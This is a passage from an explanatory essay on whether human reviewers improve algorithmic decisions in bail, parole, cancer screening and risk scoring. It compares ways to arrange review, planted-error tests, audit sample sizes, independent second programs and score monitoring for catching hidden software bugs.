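The study found that the judges' discretion raised the failure rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

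The successful judges seem to have used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent offence while on release. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the successful ones reliably, so a court could not use them to decide which judges should be allowed to override the score.

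For bail, this is strong evidence against the fourth premise, because the law there required judges to consider only the risk of failure. The judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing began, so they had less chance to learn something new than a parole panel that interviews a prisoner.

Fear of blame may affect judges too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in how many defendants failed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, possibly because it made leniency less risky for the judge. Some judges might therefore follow a mistaken recommendation to release that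 was caused by a bug.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) cites studies from Kentucky and Virginia in which judges frequently overrode advice to release and relied less on the risk scores over time. The scores led to no large and lasting rise in releases.

Green and Chen also asked members of the public to predict how defendants and loan applicants would behave. Seeing a risk score usually made their predictions more accurate, but they couldn't tell how reliable the score was or adjust how much they relied on it accordingly. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) summarises an earlier experiment in which participants were 36% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did when the defendant was Black. Judges may behave differently, but an average failure rate would hide this kind of harm.

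### New York parole refusals despite low scores

Parole boards can override a score for reasons unrelated to risk. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) examined 168 New York hearings that ended in refusal. In 85% of them, the prisoner had a low COMPAS score for violence and arrest. The board gave the original crime as its only reason in 60% of the refusals, public safety alone in 10%, and both in 30%.

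The sample can't show how often the board overrides a low score. It contains only refusals of people serving life sentences whom the board had refused before, and it came from a group that helps prisoners seek parole. No one can count how many of the refusals were mistakes either, because the prisoners stayed in prison.

When the board refuses someone because of his crime, it isn't claiming that the score is wrong, so the refusal is neither a correction nor a mistake in the sense of the fourth premise. The refusals on safety grounds are harder to defend. Only 3% of the prisoners refused on those grounds had a high score for violence and arrest, and Heller and colleagues found that commissioners often gave no specific reason for thinking them dangerous. One commissioner departed from a prisoner's low scores partly because the prisoner seemed to have "an inflated opinion" of himself, which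 is a much weaker reason to depart from a score than the broken leg in Meehl's example.

If a board like this blocks a dangerous person whose score a bug has lowered, it will do so by luck.

### Why results differ by task

Part of the difference comes from how good people are at the task without help. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) describe two experiments with the same design, each using an AI that was 73% accurate. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they made its results worse. When they had to identify birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People who are good at a task are probably better at judging when the AI is wrong.

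How easily the reviewer can check an output also matters. During a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, software can mark a possible growth and the doctor can check it by looking. In one trial, such software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40% to 55%. Checking a language model's diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this as a reason AI has helped more with images than with written cases, though no trial has tested this explanation directly.

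A reviewer also helps more if she makes different errors from the software, which is less likely when both rely on the same records, as in California. A reviewer who has spoken to the patient may be right where the software is wrong, even if she is less accurate overall.

### Reviewers who lose their skill

Even a reviewer who does more good than harm at first may get worse as she comes to rely on the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had started using AI. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

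The study wasn't randomised, so the patients may have differed or something else may have changed at the centres. It also can't show whether the decline lasted, or whether the doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention. But the drop was large for such a short period, and these were experienced doctors who had already learned to work alone.

If the reviewer in the earlier example lost the same proportion of her ability to catch errors, she would overturn about 24% of wrong outputs instead of 30%. With the bug present, she would correct 432 wrong outputs and change 410 correct ones to wrong, so her net benefit would fall from 130 cases to 22. With working software, she would add 210 errors instead of 150. The bug would have to be present about 91% of the time, instead of 54%, for her review to reduce errors overall. These figures show only how sensitive the result is to a modest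 loss of skill, because finding an adenoma isn't the same as catching a faulty output.

### What trials of working software can't measure

Defenders of human review can reply that nearly all this evidence comes from software that was working as intended. Trials of such software can measure how often reviewers replace correct outputs with wrong ones, but not how many errors reviewers would prevent if a bug appeared.

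The reply is correct, so a small loss of accuracy in a trial doesn't settle whether to keep the reviewer. In the small-bowel study, the clinicians' changes produced 21 extra errors in 4,480 decisions, or about one in 200. If a bug had raised the AI's error rate from 19% to just over 20%, and the clinicians had corrected the new errors as often as the old ones, their changes would have fixed as many errors as they introduced. Protection against such bugs may well be worth a small loss of accuracy.

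Reviewers might also catch more of the new errors if the bug produced plainly absurd results. Suppose the reviewer in the first example catches 90% of absurd outputs, and a bug makes 200 of the 9,000 right outputs absurd. She now corrects 300 + 180 = 480 errors and spoils 440 right outputs, so her review does more good than harm while the bug lasts, even though it affects only 2% of cases. If the bug instead shifted scores by a few points, she would probably catch less than the 30% of errors assumed in the original calculation.

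The reply is much less convincing for the bail judges, whose discretion led to 24 extra failures per 1,000 releases. If the algorithm had a serious bug one year in ten, the judges would have to prevent about 216 failures per 1,000 releases in that year to make up for the extra failures in the other nine. The study's figures imply a normal failure rate of about 160 per 1,000. Even if the judges undid all of the increase caused by the bug, it would have to more than double the failure rate for them to make up the difference.

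## Ways to arrange human review of each case

A court whose judges do worse than its algorithm can keep them as reviewers but change when they see the score, which cases they review and what they have to do to override the score. These choices affect how many faulty outputs reviewers catch, how many sound ones they wrongly change and how long the work takes.

### Showing the score first or last

The least demanding arrangement shows the reviewer the score from the start. Prison officials in Catalonia work this way with RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. They see the rating, then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time. Only about 18% of the prisoners RisCanvi rates as high risk go on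 to reoffend, a figure the officials don't see on the screen. Because seeing the score first pulls reviewers' judgments toward it, this arrangement is likely to expose only gross faults.

The alternative is for the reviewer to record her own judgement first, then see the score and decide whether to change it. Agudo and colleagues tested both orders on 150 members of the public, who judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. A simulated AI system gave the wrong answer in one of three cases. In that case, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's answer. But after the first group saw the AI's wrong answer, only 43% of them ended up with the right verdict, which was not clearly better than the 34% in the other group. The AI was right in the other two cases, and only 35% of the people who judged first got both right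 before seeing its answers, compared with 63% of those who had already seen them.

Professionals may hold on to their first answers more firmly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who diagnosed before seeing the AI's results changed their answer on about 5% of the findings where the AI disagreed with them. On findings that experts usually agree about, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for radiologists who saw its results from the start. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Diagnosing first did not measurably take longer, but the radiologists' speeds varied so much that the study could easily have missed a difference.

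A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before accepting advice. Other versions show the advice only on request or after a wait. According to Fogliato and colleagues, people in experiments with these versions relied less on the AI and performed better but took longer. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed some of it. Forcing people to think therefore seems to reduce reliance on wrong advice, but the experiment with malfunctioning diagnostic software showed that it doesn't reliably make a reviewer notice a fault.

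Judging first may help against hidden bugs mainly because it leaves a record. The average of many first estimates can reveal a small shift that no officer would notice in a single case. For this to work, the organisation has to keep the first estimates even when officers later change them, and officers have to use the same scale as the software. An extra minute for each of the 43,500 OxRec assessments in a year would have taken 725 hours, less than half of one full-time job.

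### Two readings and a third opinion

In English breast screening, two trained readers examine each mammogram. If they disagree about recalling the woman for more tests, a third reader or a small group decides, which is called arbitration. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, in 99,013 mammograms, first readers found 616 cancers and second readers found another 82. The second readers also recalled another 612 women, or about seven for each extra cancer.

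The readings are independent only if the second reader can't see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared centres that showed the second reader this decision with centres that hid it, using records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. Seeing a decision not to recall made almost no difference. If the second reader copies a mistaken recall, there is no disagreement to send the case to arbitration. But the centres chose their own arrangements, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

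A clinic can also use AI as one of the two readers. If the person reads the scan without seeing the AI's result, a bug that changes "recall" to "normal", or the reverse, will often cause a disagreement. A bug that attaches another woman's scan to the record won't, because both readers see the same wrong scan.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that replacing one reader with AI cut the number of human readings by 46% but raised the number of arbitrations by 60%. If each arbitration is counted as five ordinary readings, total reading time fell by 32%.

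The arbiters can still overrule the AI when it is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers arbitrated past cases from two London centres. Overall, one reader plus AI did about as well as two readers. But the arbiters rejected the AI's advice to recall 93 women who did have cancer, and 80 of these cancers were found only between screenings or at the next round. The arbiters often had some reason to reject the advice, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location.

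Radiologists may check more carefully if they know an opinion came from software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists a first reader's marks on mammograms. The radiologists' correction rate was 19.1% when they knew whether the first reader was a person or AI, and 13.6% when they didn't.

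Double reading suits images better than risk scores. Two officers who separately estimate a prisoner's chance of reoffending may easily differ by ten percentage points, so disagreements would be common even if the software were sound.

### Review only when the software is unsure

A clinic can save more work by letting software decide the cases it classifies with high confidence and sending the rest to people. Researchers tested this on old records of more than 41,000 Dutch mammograms, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025). A woman would need no further tests if the software classified her mammogram as normal with high confidence, and would be recalled if it classified the mammogram as suspicious with high confidence. Two radiologists would read the others. The rates of recall and cancer detection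 were about the same as with ordinary screening.

This arrangement works badly against many hidden bugs, because the fault may corrupt the confidence figure too. One of the measures in the Dutch study, which Healthcare in Europe describes, was the entropy of the software's estimated chance of cancer. For a chance p, entropy is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 1 when p, the software's estimate of the probability of cancer, is 50%, where the software is least certain. It falls to 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. Suppose a woman has cancer, and the software would put p at 30% if it worked correctly. The entropy would be 0.88, so her case would go to the radiologists. Now suppose a bug darkens every image from one X-ray machine, and the software puts p at 2% instead. The entropy is then 0.14, so the software clears her without sending her case to the radiologists, who might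 have seen the cancer.

The same thing happens with a simple risk score. Suppose a practice reviews only heart-risk scores between 9% and 12%, close to the treatment threshold. The woman whose arthritis the QRISK2 calculator missed should have scored 11%, but the calculator gave her 8%, so her case would not be reviewed.

Some faults produce data so unusual that a good measure of uncertainty would react to them. But *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* warns that its certainty display didn't cover inputs unlike the training data. Faults in data mapping often produce such inputs, so a clinic that uses this arrangement needs a separate check on the inputs, and people should still review some of the cases the software was sure about.

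When software refers a case to a radiologist, the radiologist can still read it independently. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, the software referred both suspicious and uncertain mammograms without showing the radiologist which were which.

### Review of only one kind of outcome

People can instead review every refusal but no approvals, or the reverse. They then find only the bugs that cause wrong decisions of the kind they review. Louisiana's parole panels, for example, never see the prisoners whose scores are too high by mistake.

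It usually makes sense to review refusals in parole and normal results in screening, because errors in these outcomes would otherwise stay hidden. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated a similar arrangement for liver cancer. Radiologists rechecked images in which one program found no lesion and images that another classified as not needing a recall. Their workload fell by 54.5%, and they missed no more cancers than with ordinary screening, within the study's margin.

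A clinic can also restrict what the software can change. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A panel of senior readers then reviewed only the women whom the first readers had cleared and the AI had flagged for recall. A bug in this software could waste the panel's time or keep the panel from finding extra cancers, but couldn't cancel a recall that the first readers had already decided on. However, this arrangement doesn't reduce the clinic's reading work.

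### Making overrides harder

An organisation can let reviewers override any output but require written reasons, as with OxRec, or a supervisor's approval, as with Allegheny's "mandatory" cases. Such rules could discourage good overrides as well as careless ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort.

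Whether the rule helps depends on which overrides it prevents. In the earlier example, the working software got 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong, and the reviewer overturned 30% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones.

| Rule | Wrong outputs overturned | Right outputs overturned | Effect on errors | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons needed | 30% | 5% | 150 more | 14.3% |
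| Reasons halve all overrides | 15% | 2.5% | 75 more | 14.3% |
| Reasons mostly prevent bad overrides | 24% | 2% | 60 fewer | 7.7% |

If the rule discourages good and bad overrides equally, it halves the harm the reviewer does while the software works, but also the good she does when a bug appears. To prevent mainly bad overrides, the form could ask for a fact that someone else can check, as in Meehl's broken-leg case. The organisation could also ask her to explain in a sentence why she accepts a score far from her own first estimate, so that agreeing isn't always less work than disagreeing.

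Written reasons can also help to expose a bug if a supervisor reads those from many officers together.

### What reviewers need in any arrangement

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's work an overlooked part of AI oversight. Most obviously, reviewers need enough time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that targets and time pressure turn review into routine acceptance. This is plausible, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found mixed evidence on time pressure and automation bias, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. An organisation can test how many errors its own reviewers catch at different speeds.

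Reviewers also need information that the algorithm lacks, such as the court records that could have filled the gaps in California's arrest data.

Reviewers should also see the factors behind a score, in the form the software used them, so that a doctor, for example, can spot a missing diagnosis. More elaborate displays may do less good. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the screen that people used to check the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not noticeably more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent that wrote programs, some of which had defects that weren't visible. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident, partly because they made general checks that couldn't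 reveal them. A reviewer may therefore need to know which check would expose a likely fault, such as comparing the patient's name on the scan with the name on the record.

Reviewers also need feedback on outcomes, although a parole board can get it only for the people it releases. Practice alone may not help, because Spatola reports that people who got used to direct answers from an AI system later became worse at spotting even obvious errors.

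A reviewer also needs the authority to change the decision, which Arkansas's nurses lost. An officer may have this authority on paper but rarely use it if her manager questions her every time she overrides the algorithm and never when she agrees with it.

Finally, reviewers need a way to report a suspected fault separately from the decision. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and checked an AI system's ratings. The researchers had deliberately made some of the AI ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of these planted errors and 10% of the sound ratings. Yet they changed their own ratings almost as often after seeing a sound AI rating (17%) as after seeing a planted error (21%), so their final ratings would have revealed little about which AI ratings they doubted. A button marked "this score looks wrong" could record a reviewer's suspicion even when the reviewer leaves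 the decision unchanged.

Someone then has to collect the reports. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes people who correct individual outputs from people who watch the system over many cases and can have it redesigned. It recommends channels of communication between the two groups. The people who receive the reports also need to know what the program is meant to do. When the West Midlands screening unit queried its software in 2017, the supplier checked only whether the program followed its existing rule.

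### Planted errors

An organisation can meet all these conditions and still have reviewers who miss most faults. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which might record whether reviewers have had training, with tests of whether their oversight works. One such test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

Airports test security officers in a similar way. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. The officer doesn't know in advance which bags have been altered, and learns afterwards whether she caught the image. Real threats are so rare that she would otherwise get almost no feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that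 officers at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. But officers rated about a third of the images as unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, so they may learn to spot fake images instead of real weapons.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tried the method in a hospital by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They used invented names and blocked the official reports. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same mammograms in a test session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. The test session differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that when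 a reviewer knows she is being tested, her score will overstate how well she does her ordinary work.

Planting more targets doesn't necessarily make people better at telling targets from everything else. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers search images for simulated tumours. Either one person viewed each image, with many targets added, or two people viewed each image, with none added. The added targets led to more hits but also more false alarms, with no clear gain in discrimination (d′). A clinic should therefore count how often reviewers question correct outputs as well as how many planted errors they catch. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) similarly warns that measures against automation bias can make people discount good advice.

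To test whether reviewers catch hidden bugs, a clinic would have to plant wrong software outputs, which neither the airports nor Evans and colleagues did. It could show a reviewer a flipped image or a score with one factor left out, then correct it before anyone acted on it. The test would measure the whole staff's performance more precisely than one person's. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40%, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. If 50 similarly skilled reviewers each see 20 and catch 40% overall, the margin is about plus or minus three points. The test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

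### A design for a screening clinic

Suppose a clinic screens women for breast cancer. One radiologist reads each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI reads it separately. If they disagree, two senior readers decide together. The clinic tells them which opinion came from the AI, because knowing this may make them check it more carefully. If they reject the AI's advice to recall a woman, they record why.

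The clinic doesn't let the AI clear anyone alone, because a bug could make it confidently wrong. This takes more human work than confidence-based referral but less than using two human readers. At the arbitration rates in one of the centres that Warren and colleagues studied, the clinic would have 3,760 arbitrations a year instead of the 1,560 it would have with two human readers, but 40,000 ordinary readings instead of 80,000. If each arbitration counts as five readings, the total falls by about a third, from 87,800 to 58,800. The saving would be nearer 30% in practice, because the AI couldn't process about 9% of the cases in that study, and those cases would still need two people.

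Each month, a named member of staff counts the AI's recalls and its disagreements with the radiologists, separately for each X-ray machine. If the AI normally recalls one woman in ten but hasn't recalled any of the last 300 women X-rayed on one machine, the clinic stops using the AI for that machine and has two people read those mammograms. Every fortnight, each radiologist gets a planted mammogram with a known cancer, under an invented name so that no patient can receive the wrong letter. These checks would not help a woman whom the invitation software had failed to invite.

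### A design for a parole board

Suppose a parole board decides 5,000 cases a year in panels of three, using a points score that staff can check by hand. Every eligible prisoner gets a hearing whatever his score, because without one he could not challenge a score that was too high. He receives the completed score sheet two weeks before the hearing so he can dispute a wrong entry, as Glenn Rodríguez tried to do.

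After reading the file and interviewing the prisoner, each member of the parole panel privately estimates the prisoner's chance of reoffending and records it before seeing the score and the points that make it up. This takes each member two minutes per case, or 500 hours a year in total. If the panel's average estimate differs from the score by more than 20 points, staff recalculate the score from the original documents before the vote.

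Parole board members record their reasons about risk separately from their reasons about punishment, because a refusal based on the crime is not evidence about whether the risk score is right. To depart from the score because of risk, they must name a fact that someone else can check. If they want to refuse parole because of risk to a prisoner with a low score, the board's chair must also approve. This may discourage some justified refusals when a bug has made scores too low. The board accepts this drawback because a wrongly refused prisoner cannot prove the mistake, and because the chair has staff recalculate the score before deciding.

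Every three months, an analyst compares the members' first estimates with the software's scores, grouped by prison, age and type of offence. If the members' estimates are five points above the scores for one prison but match them elsewhere, the members may be prejudiced against prisoners there, or the software may be misreading that prison's records. Recalculating 50 of those scores by hand would help show which.

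The parole board tests its members in training sessions, where they review old files, some with altered scores. It doesn't plant wrong scores in real hearings, because a mistake could keep someone in prison. Members know they are being tested in training, so the board should expect them to catch fewer errors in real hearings.

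## Checks that find bugs without a reviewer on every case

The fifth premise of the hidden-bug argument is that no cheaper check works as well as a reviewer. In the known cases, reviewers mostly had to judge whether a number looked plausible, and a score that is wrong by five points usually looks plausible. Other checks compare the number with something more exact, such as a second calculation, last month's scores or the affected person's knowledge of the facts.

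### Recalculating a few cases by hand

If a tool's formula is published, an analyst can calculate a score in a spreadsheet and compare it with the software's score. For OxRec, she would look up the weights for a person's 13 answers, add them and put the total into the formula. Because both calculations use the same answers, the scores should agree exactly, and even a half-point difference would show that something was wrong.

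*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports that every OxRec probability was wrong, though some of the errors rounded to zero. In principle, one correct recalculation could have exposed the fault at any time from 2018, but the analyst would have had to choose the case with some care. The coding faults had no net effect for someone detained for less than six months who didn't misuse drugs, so an analyst who recalculated such a case and allowed for the two factors missing from the Dutch version would have found nothing wrong. Recalculating the probability for a man detained for a year would have exposed the swap at once.

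She would also have had to repeat the check after any repair, in case the programmers had corrected only the swap. The inspectorate recommends verifying the software again after every change.

If the analyst had recalculated a QRISK2 score using inputs copied from the calculator's own screen, she would have got the same wrong score, because the formula was correct. To find the missing diagnosis codes, she would have had to read the diagnoses in the patient's record herself.

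### How many cases to audit

When nobody knows which cases a bug might affect, an auditor can take an audit sample, a random set of decided cases, and re-examine each one in depth. Let f be the share of cases that the bug affects, and d the chance that the auditor spots the fault when she examines an affected case. Each case in the sample then exposes the bug with probability f × d, and the chance that none of n cases exposes it is (1 − fd)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding the bug, she sets that equal to 5%:

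(1 − fd)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − fd) = ln(0.05)

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − fd)

If the bug affects 2% of cases and the auditor spots it in 80% of those, fd is 0.016 and n is −2.996 ÷ −0.01613, or about 186 cases. This is the rule of three, adjusted for an auditor who sometimes misses the bug. The required sample grows quickly as bugs get rarer or auditors get less thorough.

| Share of cases affected | Cases needed if the auditor spots 80% | Cases needed if she spots 20% |
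|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 74 |
| 2% | 186 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 3,744 | 14,978 |

At half an hour each, 186 cases would take 93 hours. Dutch probation officers would need 7,250 hours a year to spend ten minutes considering each of their 43,500 OxRec scores.

The formula assumes that the auditor's misses are random from case to case. If she misreads "ex-smoker" the same way the programmer did, d is zero and no sample is large enough. An auditor who only reads the file and asks whether the score seems reasonable will also have a very low d for small errors, since she is doing what the reviewers did. She also has to draw her sample from everyone the software should have handled. A sample of women who received screening invitations would include none of the women the program had left out.

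Audits also take time to find a bug. An auditor who reviews 186 cases spread evenly over a year will need about 62 of them, on average, to find the bug in this example, which will take about four months. If the software scores 43,500 people a year, the bug will affect about 290 of them in that time.

### Testing the installed program

Programmers can store invented cases with known right answers and run them automatically through the installed program every night. For QRISK2, they could have invented one patient for each diagnosis code that ought to raise the score. If the calculator left the arthritis field blank for an invented patient with an arthritis code, the test would fail, however few real patients had that code. Such tests can find rare faults that a random audit sample would probably miss, provided somebody thinks to write them.

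Random test cases are a weaker check. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) accepted programs only after each had passed 200 random tests, yet they later found 45 faults in those programs. One fault was a wrong index letter in a list of coordinates, which caused wrong results in 1,297 of a million tests. A program with only that fault would have a 77% chance of passing 200 random tests.

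Software that reads mammograms has no published formula to test against, but a clinic can store 100 images with their original results and rerun the software on them after every update. Any unexplained change would be a reason to stop and investigate. This check wouldn't reveal a fault that was there from the start, or one in the X-ray machine.

### A second program written independently

A computer can compare the installed program with a separately written one on millions of cases, but the two may share mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object, without discussing it with one another. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed in a million tests.

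If the programs had failed independently, two or more of them would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the instructions, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

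Shared failures are a serious problem for engineers who hoped to keep an aircraft or a reactor safe by using several programs. They matter less to someone looking for bugs, who only needs two programs to disagree somewhere. One program in the experiment failed on 323 tests, and another failed on all of those too, so comparing the two might never have exposed the first program's mistakes. But the second program also failed on 613 other tests, and the comparison would have revealed those failures.

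Many faults in medical and justice software have been slips that a second programmer would be unlikely to repeat, such as swapping two formulas or mistyping a weight. The second programmer should work from the published research, not the first team's design document, because a mistake in that document would end up in both programs.

Writing a second program used to be expensive, but AI can now do it cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write and run code. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those made no errors in a million tests. Among the rest, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, against about 115 expected by chance, even though they came from different companies' models and used three programming languages. Many made the same error, drawing the circle that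 passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Taking a majority vote among three of the programs cut the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused over half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173 per million. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The gain was smaller still when the same model wrote all the programs, so an agency that wants a second program should at least have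 a different model write it.

A second program can also run alongside the first on every real case. Knight and Leveson mention that the Airbus A310's flap control system ran two programs and disconnected itself if they disagreed by more than a set amount. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. A parole or heart-risk system could withhold the score and send the case to a person when its programs disagree. Running the second program costs almost nothing per case, and it protects the patient or prisoner whose case is being decided that day, which a later audit can't do. But if both programs read the same faulty record, they will produce the same wrong score.

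### AI tools that compare code with research papers

AI can also do what the Dutch inspectors did and compare the code with the paper that describes the method. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 models on 92 real discrepancies between scientific papers and their code, all reported by other researchers. The best models found 43 of them (46.7%).

OxRec's bug would probably have been easier to find than most of these, because its wrong weight contradicted a number printed in a journal. The models struggled particularly with long programs and with details that the papers had left out. *Dude* (2026) has since reported finding more discrepancies, with fewer false alarms, by using several AI agents. Some start from the paper's claims and look for matching code, and others start from the code and look for anything the paper should have mentioned. Stronger models than the ones in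 *SciCoQA* are also now available.

The real examples in *SciCoQA* come mostly from AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about hospital or parole software. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also left out ordinary bugs unrelated to a paper's description of its method. A tool that misses half of the discrepancies can't show that a program is correct, but it costs little to run, and a programmer can confirm or reject each discrepancy it reports. The tool needs access to the installed code, so outsiders couldn't run it on COMPAS, whose maker keeps the formula secret.

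### Watching scores and outcomes

An agency can monitor calibration while the software is in use. If OxRec gave 1,000 people a 35% chance of a new offence when the correct figure was 40%, the agency would expect 350 of them to reoffend but would see about 400. Chance usually moves the count by only about 15, so the gap would be clear. But the swap made some scores too high and others too low, so the errors could have partly cancelled out in a check of everyone together. To avoid this, the agency would have had to check people separately by time in detention.

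The result would also have come at least two years late, and it would not have shown whether the cause was a bug, drift, unsuitable Swedish weights or supervision that prevented some offences, so someone would still have had to check the code.

Monitoring the scores is much faster because nobody has to wait for outcomes. With about 3,600 scores a month and a standard deviation of 15 points, chance moves the monthly average by only about a quarter of a point, so a jump of two points just after an update would deserve immediate attention. This method suits bugs that appear suddenly. It would not have caught the bugs in OxRec or QRISK2, which were faulty from their first day in use and had no earlier, sound scores for comparison. It is also poor at catching bugs that affect few people, since lowering 2% of scores by five points moves the average by only a tenth of a point.

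Counting inputs can find some of these bugs. A doctor's practice could compare the number of patients whose records list rheumatoid arthritis with the number the heart-risk calculator treats as having it. If the records show 80 and the calculator counts only 60, the software is probably missing a code. This check works even if the bug has been there for years.

### Scheduled outside reviews

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) reports that consultants found PATTERN's scoring errors during the annual review that US law requires, by going through the data and program files its developers had used. Measuring the tool's accuracy might not have revealed the errors.

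The same review shows that an accuracy study may reveal little about software in use. It reports AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776 for people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019, because the consultants needed three years of later arrests. These people had left before prisons began using the version with the errors in January 2020, as the National Institute of Justice explains elsewhere. The consultants calculated their scores later from old records. The result is therefore good evidence for the formula but very little evidence about the copy that prisons now run. A yearly review could cover both if the reviewers also recalculated some recently issued scores.

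Outside reviews can find problems that no one could see in a single case. The consultants found, for instance, that PATTERN overestimated the general reoffending risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. A prison officer could not have detected this model error from one prisoner's score.

### Letting the affected person check

The person a score describes usually has the strongest reason to check it, and also knows many of the facts. If an agency shows people their inputs, the points for each and the result, thousands of them can check for errors. Most will notice nothing, but if 5% of the people affected by a bug spot and report it, the audit formula gives a 95% chance of at least one report once 59 people are affected. A bug that affects 2% of 43,500 people a year will affect 59 people in about 25 days.

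These auditors are biased. A prisoner will complain about a score that is too high but has every reason to keep quiet about one that is too low, so appeals would have done little to correct OxRec's underestimates. Patients don't have the same incentive to hide an error, but a patient who sees "heart risk 8%" can't tell that it should be 11%. She could, however, easily correct a line that wrongly says she doesn't have arthritis.

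An appeal can help the person who brings it, although Glenn Rodríguez's experience with COMPAS shows how slow and uncertain that can be. It helps others only if the office that hears appeals also finds and corrects other cases with the same mistake, which officials in Washington State put off doing. The office could require a search for such cases within a week or two of confirming any software error.

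### Finding a fault and repairing it

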